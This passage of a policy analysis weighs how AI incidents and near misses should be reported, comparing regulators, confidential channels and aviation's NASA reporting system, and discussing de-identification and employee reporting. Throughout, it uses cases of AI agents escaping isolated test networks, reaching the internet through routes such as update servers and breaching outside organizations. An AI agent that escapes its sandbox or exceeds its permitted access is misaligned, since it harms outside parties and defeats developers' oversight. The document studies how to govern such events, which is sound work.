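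Bloomberg's sources said the Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organizations based in the EU. Formal proceedings could begin in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. In its September assessment, Anthropic blamed a setup error for its incidents and said it had notified everyone affected.

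Some lawyers doubt that the Commission has a case, because both companies' incidents happened during testing and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the companies could answer that they had intended to run contained tests. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk properly during internal research.

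If the lawyers are right that the exemption covers a test that goes wrong and harms an outside organization, the Commission may be unable to act on some of the clearest warnings about a model before its release. But a broad reading of the Commission's powers could make companies more reluctant to describe failed tests, including those that harmed nobody.

The disclosures so far are little evidence of how companies will respond to the threat of fines. OpenAI and Anthropic made their first disclosures before the Commission could fine them. Anthropic described the January incident after the Commission gained that power, but by then it had publicly committed to investigating such events. The hacked organizations also had to be told, and any of them could have gone to the authorities or the press. A developer in that position, like a pilot whose climb appears on radar, gains little by staying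 silent.

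## Whether a body without enforcement powers should receive AI reports

Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent's hacking skills on a network that should be isolated. The agent finds a route to the internet, but an engineer notices and shuts it down before it reaches anyone else's computers. Nobody outside the company knows. Like the captain who climbed 600 feet too high, the engineer has learned something that could help others, since other developers may have set up their tests the same way.

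California, New York and the EU probably do not require a report of this near miss, since their rules mostly concern serious harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI. The developer could publish an account, but this would give evidence to regulators and useful information to competitors while bringing the developer little benefit. Several proposals would change this by sending the report to a different recipient or limiting what the recipient may do with it.

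### Proposals to separate reports from penalties

In a 2026 law journal article, Michael Chatzipanagiotis argued that the EU should apply aviation's principles to incident reports under its AI Act. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reports that Chatzipanagiotis wanted the EU to separate reporting from liability and create independent authorities to investigate incidents. Ansari adds that without separate investigators, companies tend to suppress reports and regulators to politicize them.

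Independent investigators would do the NTSB's job, so these changes would not create an AI counterpart to NASA. Decoupling reports from liability limits how the authorities can use them, but the EU could do this and still have the regulator receive every report.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to work out what a company should record when an attacker compromises an AI agent. It argues that the EU's aviation regulation shows reporting can be mandatory without the person who reports being punished, and that a similar approach could support the AI Act. The precedent is only partly relevant, because the aviation regulation mainly protects individual workers, while the AI Act's duties fall on companies.

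Other proposals would keep a regulator but add a second channel. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied reporting in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. They found that few systems try both to learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. A company is unlikely to voluntarily report its mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them. Wei and Heim suggest that governments with both goals may need two systems, for example a voluntary one like the FAA's and another that lets the public report harm and prompt an audit.

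*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned from outside experts, cited NASA's system as a precedent. It proposed mandatory reports from developers, voluntary reports from users, and safe harbors, which promise leniency to those who meet certain conditions. SB 53, which California enacted later that year, required developers to report but did not stop the state from using their reports against them.

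*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes possible terms for a safe harbor. A company that audits itself systematically, discloses problems promptly and corrects them would face reduced penalties, except in serious or bad-faith cases. The FAA offers airlines similar terms, and the Southwest case showed that they fail if nobody checks that the company has stopped the violation. *FLARE-AI* (2026) discusses another kind of safe harbor, for outside researchers who look for flaws in good faith and risk legal action when they report them.

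AI reports could also go to a federal hub. Wei and Heim cite bills from 2024 that would have established or explored voluntary reporting at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which now houses the US testing center. An article on Gizmodo proposes an AI version of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a joint government and industry group. In the AI version, companies, regulators and academics would meet to look for hazards before they cause harm. Such a group could compare information that companies already want to share, but it would give them no new reason to reveal an embarrassing near miss.

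### The case for reporting to a regulator

The EU pursues both goals in one system. The European Commission describes the AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems as a way to detect risks early and ensure accountability. The best argument for this approach is that a warning is of little use to a body that cannot make anyone act on it. If the engineer's employer kept testing on the same leaky network, a regulator could order it to stop, but a body like NASA could only try to persuade it to.

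Ansari considers drug safety the right model for monitoring AI systems after release. Drug regulators collect reports of side effects themselves, and Ansari thinks having a regulator collect AI reports would help where the company deploying a system has a reason to hide problems. Unlike the engineer's near miss, a drug's side effects are visible to patients and doctors, who can report them without the manufacturer's cooperation.

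US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy test advanced models and would fine a developer at least $1 million a day for deploying a model without complying. A single department would see any dangerous results and have the power to act on them. But developers would have a strong reason to tell its testers no more than the law required.

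According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This gives companies much weaker protection than use immunity, because the Commission could still use the facts in a developer's report to prove a violation.

In many countries, leniency would offer companies little because they face no penalty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that ten of the twenty jurisdictions imposed no duty of their own to report serious AI incidents. Only three provisions stated both a deadline and a consequence for failing to report, and two of those came from the EU.

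### How closely AI resembles aviation

The captain risks losing their own license by reporting a mistake, but under the AI laws the reports come from companies, which, like Southwest, may profit from the danger they describe. For example, a developer that suspends its tests to rebuild a network could fall behind its competitors.

AI incidents are also harder to compare. NASA receives thousands of reports a month, and altitude deviations are easy to compare because each involves an assigned altitude and an actual one. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI researchers have not settled what separates a near miss from an incident, or whether a recurring failure counts once or many times. If the agent tried the same route to the internet in 500 parallel tests, one developer might report one event and another 500.

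*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) adds that AI incident databases cover many industries and lack aviation's specialist investigators. A narrower system, such as one for escapes from test environments, could avoid some of these problems. These escapes are similar enough to compare, and OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each disclosed at least one in 2026.

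The biggest difference between aviation and AI is how much the enforcer can find out by itself. The FAA can see the captain's climb on radar, but an AI regulator has no similar view of a developer's internal tests, and a near miss has no victim to complain. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that developers can collect full data on incidents in their own systems, but public databases cannot.

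A waiver is less appealing to a developer that expects nobody to find out about an event, since it has no penalty to escape. The regulator also gives up more by granting use immunity in such cases, because the developer's report might be the regulator's only evidence. It might still be better off granting immunity, because otherwise it would probably have neither a case nor a warning. That argument is much weaker for events that an audit would have uncovered.

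Developers can miss incidents too. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Companies may also delete records that an investigation needs. EU law requires them to keep logs from high-risk AI systems for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short to investigate an attack that develops slowly. Anthropic discovered its January 2026 break-in only in August, and a company that kept similar logs for just six months might have deleted them by then.

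NASA's analysts know what to ask people who file reports because they have worked in aviation. The American and British testing institutes are the closest equivalents in AI because their staff test advanced models. California's Office of Emergency Services mainly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, and would need outside expertise to judge whether a developer's explanation made sense. Hiring developers' former employees would help, but some may own shares or have close friends at those companies. Their knowledge may also go out of date faster than a retired captain's.

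Even a recipient with the right experts needs someone to act on its warnings. NASA's alerts often lead to no reported fix, even though the FAA can order many changes. Congress has not created a federal AI regulator, so if a developer refused to correct a flaw that the US testing center had found, the center would have no equivalent of the FAA to turn to.

### Hiding one developer among six

Removing a pilot's name works because so many other pilots could have written the same report. Suppose there are 60,000 airline pilots and six frontier developers, and that each detail left in a report fits half of the remaining candidates:

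| Details left in the report | Pilots who fit | Developers who fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60,000 | 6 |
| 1 | 30,000 | 3 |
| 2 | 15,000 | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 7,500 | 1 |
| 16 | About 1 | 1 |

If each detail rules out half the remaining candidates, it takes about log₂N details to identify one candidate among N, which is 15.9 for the pilots and 2.6 for the developers. Real details do not divide the candidates so evenly, but the difference between the two groups is large enough that this hardly matters.

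A useful report on the engineer's near miss would contain far more than three details. Pustozerova and colleagues want reports on agents to cover their memory, tools, permissions and connections to other agents. If only one company's model divides its work among agents in a particular way, that detail alone would identify the developer. Analysts could use broader categories, but a rare combination of them can be just as revealing.

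Publishing only totals would not solve the problem. Suppose the six developers file 12 near-miss reports in a year, three in each of four categories. If the recipient publishes only categories with at least five reports, it can publish nothing. If it publishes all four totals, a developer that filed two of the three reports in a category knows that a competitor filed the third. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a company could even file reports designed to expose a competitor's incident this way.

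The recipient could instead publish the lesson without describing the incident. For example, it could warn developers to check whether test machines can reach the internet through a software-update server, which would not identify anyone if many developers used such servers. But readers would not learn how the agent found the route or whether the same defense would work for them. NASA's readers can learn from a pilot's detailed account because removing a few facts is usually enough to protect the pilot.

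A separate recipient cannot hide a developer from a regulator the way NASA hides a pilot from the FAA, because the regulator could probably guess from even a short account which company had sent it. However carefully the recipient removed the company's name, the company would still need a legal limit on how the regulator could use the report.

### Evaluation reports

The case for a separate recipient is weaker for evaluation reports. A regulator can require particular tests and demand missing results, but it cannot demand an account of an event it has never heard of. A developer also plans its tests and knows it may have to report the results, so these reports are more like the flight-recorder data that airlines collect routinely, or an airline's disclosure of its maintenance problems, than a captain's account of a mistake.

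De-identification would also make an evaluation report much less useful. A regulator deciding whether a model is safe to release has to know which model the developer tested and which safeguards were in place. Confidential handling can protect trade secrets and dangerous technical details without hiding the company's name. A recipient with legal powers could also demand evidence that a private evaluator such as METR can only request.

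But punishing bad results could discourage careful testing. Suppose one developer runs 200 difficult tests and finds ten dangerous behaviors, while another runs 20 easy ones and finds none. A regulator that penalized the first developer for its results would encourage others to copy the second. SB 53 partly avoids this problem because it does not count a model's deception as an incident when a test is designed to provoke it. A regulator could similarly penalize developers only if they conceal a dangerous ability they discover or release the model without adequate safeguards.

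Some events belong in both an evaluation report and an incident report. The engineer's agent, for example, found the route to the internet during an evaluation. Its skill at hacking should be covered in the evaluation report. The incident report should include why the network was open and how the engineer noticed.

### Employees as reporters

The engineer is more like the captain than the company is. Perhaps the engineer left the route open by mistake and wants to warn people at other companies. The engineer has no license to build AI that a regulator could suspend, because none exists, so a waiver of government penalties would not help. The engineer is more likely to fear being fired, or being sued for revealing confidential information.

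*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticized one developer's safety framework because it let employees raise concerns but did not guarantee them anonymity or protection from retaliation. The review gave the company 25 percent for its "speak-up culture". California's SB 53 bars retaliation against certain safety staff who disclose catastrophic dangers or violations of the law, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel.

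These whistleblower protections suit an employee who believes the company is doing something dangerous or illegal, but they may not cover an engineer who reports an honest mistake of their own that harmed nobody. NASA's system also protects people who describe their own errors. An AI version would need to do the same and override confidentiality agreements for reports to the approved recipient.

De-identification would protect an AI engineer less than it protects a pilot, because the engineer's employer already knows so much about the event. A company may have 3,000 employees but only eight who worked on the test described in a report. Three details that each ruled out half of the remaining candidates would identify the engineer. The company would therefore have to promise not to punish honest reports, and an outside body would need to be able to investigate if it broke that promise.

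American railroads offer a possible model, in which an outside body receives reports and a local team looks for fixes. At an AI developer, the team could close the route to the internet while the outside body warned other companies. But employees might not trust the arrangement at first, as happened at one large railroad.

Employees could also add to what companies report. Wei and Heim describe a study of aircraft collisions with wildlife in which the FAA's air traffic staff provided 7 percent of the reports in the agency's database and extra information on another 7 percent. The FAA runs at least eight voluntary reporting programs for different groups of aviation workers. In AI, a cloud provider might notice unusual network traffic that the developer missed, but only the developer's engineers could explain what an AI agent had been told to do.

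### Three ways to divide the work

Governments could give all incident reports to a separate recipient, give them to a regulator that may not use them for punishment, or divide them by severity:

| | Separate recipient | One agency with a legal wall | Two channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the engineer's near miss? | A body that cannot punish anyone | The regulator's reporting staff | A body that cannot punish anyone |
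| Who receives a report of serious harm? | The same body | The same staff | The regulator |
| Can the regulator use the report as evidence? | No | No | Only if it concerns serious harm |
| Who can order a fix? | Nobody, unless the recipient involves a regulator | The regulator | The regulator, but only if it learns of the danger |

The best argument for a separate recipient is that people can trust it even if they distrust the regulator, as pilots trusted NASA in 1976. A separate recipient would probably be most valuable to employees, who might never report their own mistakes to a regulator.

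The main problem with a body without enforcement powers would be that it could neither conceal which developer was involved nor make that developer act. Sending it reports of serious harm would also be hard to justify to the victims, because the regulator could not use the company's account of what happened to them.

One agency with a legal wall could respond faster, because the staff who read about the engineer's near miss could immediately order other developers to check their networks. Denmark's experience in aviation suggests that people will report to a regulator if the law protects them.

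The wall would be hard to enforce, however. Suppose the agency learns from a protected report that an agent escaped through a software-update server. The next month it demands every developer's records for such servers and finds a violation at the company that reported. If the company objected that the evidence came from its report, the agency could answer that the inspection was routine. A ban on using any information derived from reports, like the one that protects pilots, would help, but a court would still have to decide whether the report prompted the inspection. If companies expected to lose such disputes, they would report as little as they could.

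Two reporting channels, one to the regulator and one confidential, would let the regulator pursue serious harm without deterring people from reporting near misses. American aviation already separates accidents from lesser events in roughly this way, and Wei and Heim's findings support this option. It seems the best fit for AI, especially if employees could use the confidential channel without their employers' permission.

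The main weakness of such a body would be in handling incidents that could belong either in its confidential channel or with the regulator. On the day an AI agent escapes, an engineer may not know whether it reached an outside computer. If the company files a confidential report and a victim appears a week later, the regulator will want to use that report. A fair rule would require the company to report to the regulator once it learned of serious harm, and would protect the first report unless the company had filed it in bad faith. Companies would still be tempted to describe doubtful cases as near misses.

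The confidential channel might also receive almost no reports, because a developer gains little by reporting an event that nobody else can detect. Sidhu and colleagues explain that some researchers want governments to require reports of every incident and near miss, but this could overwhelm the people who read them. A narrower requirement could cover events such as an agent escaping its test environment, with the reports given the same protection against use in enforcement. Auditors could then check a sample of each developer's logs for unreported escapes.

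Governments would also need to show that someone was using the channel. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national policies, separately assesses whether a government has an official channel, whether the channel covers near misses, and whether the government has published records of handling actual incidents. If only six companies were likely to report, the body receiving their reports could publish the warnings it had sent and the fixes that followed, even if it could not safely say who had reported what.
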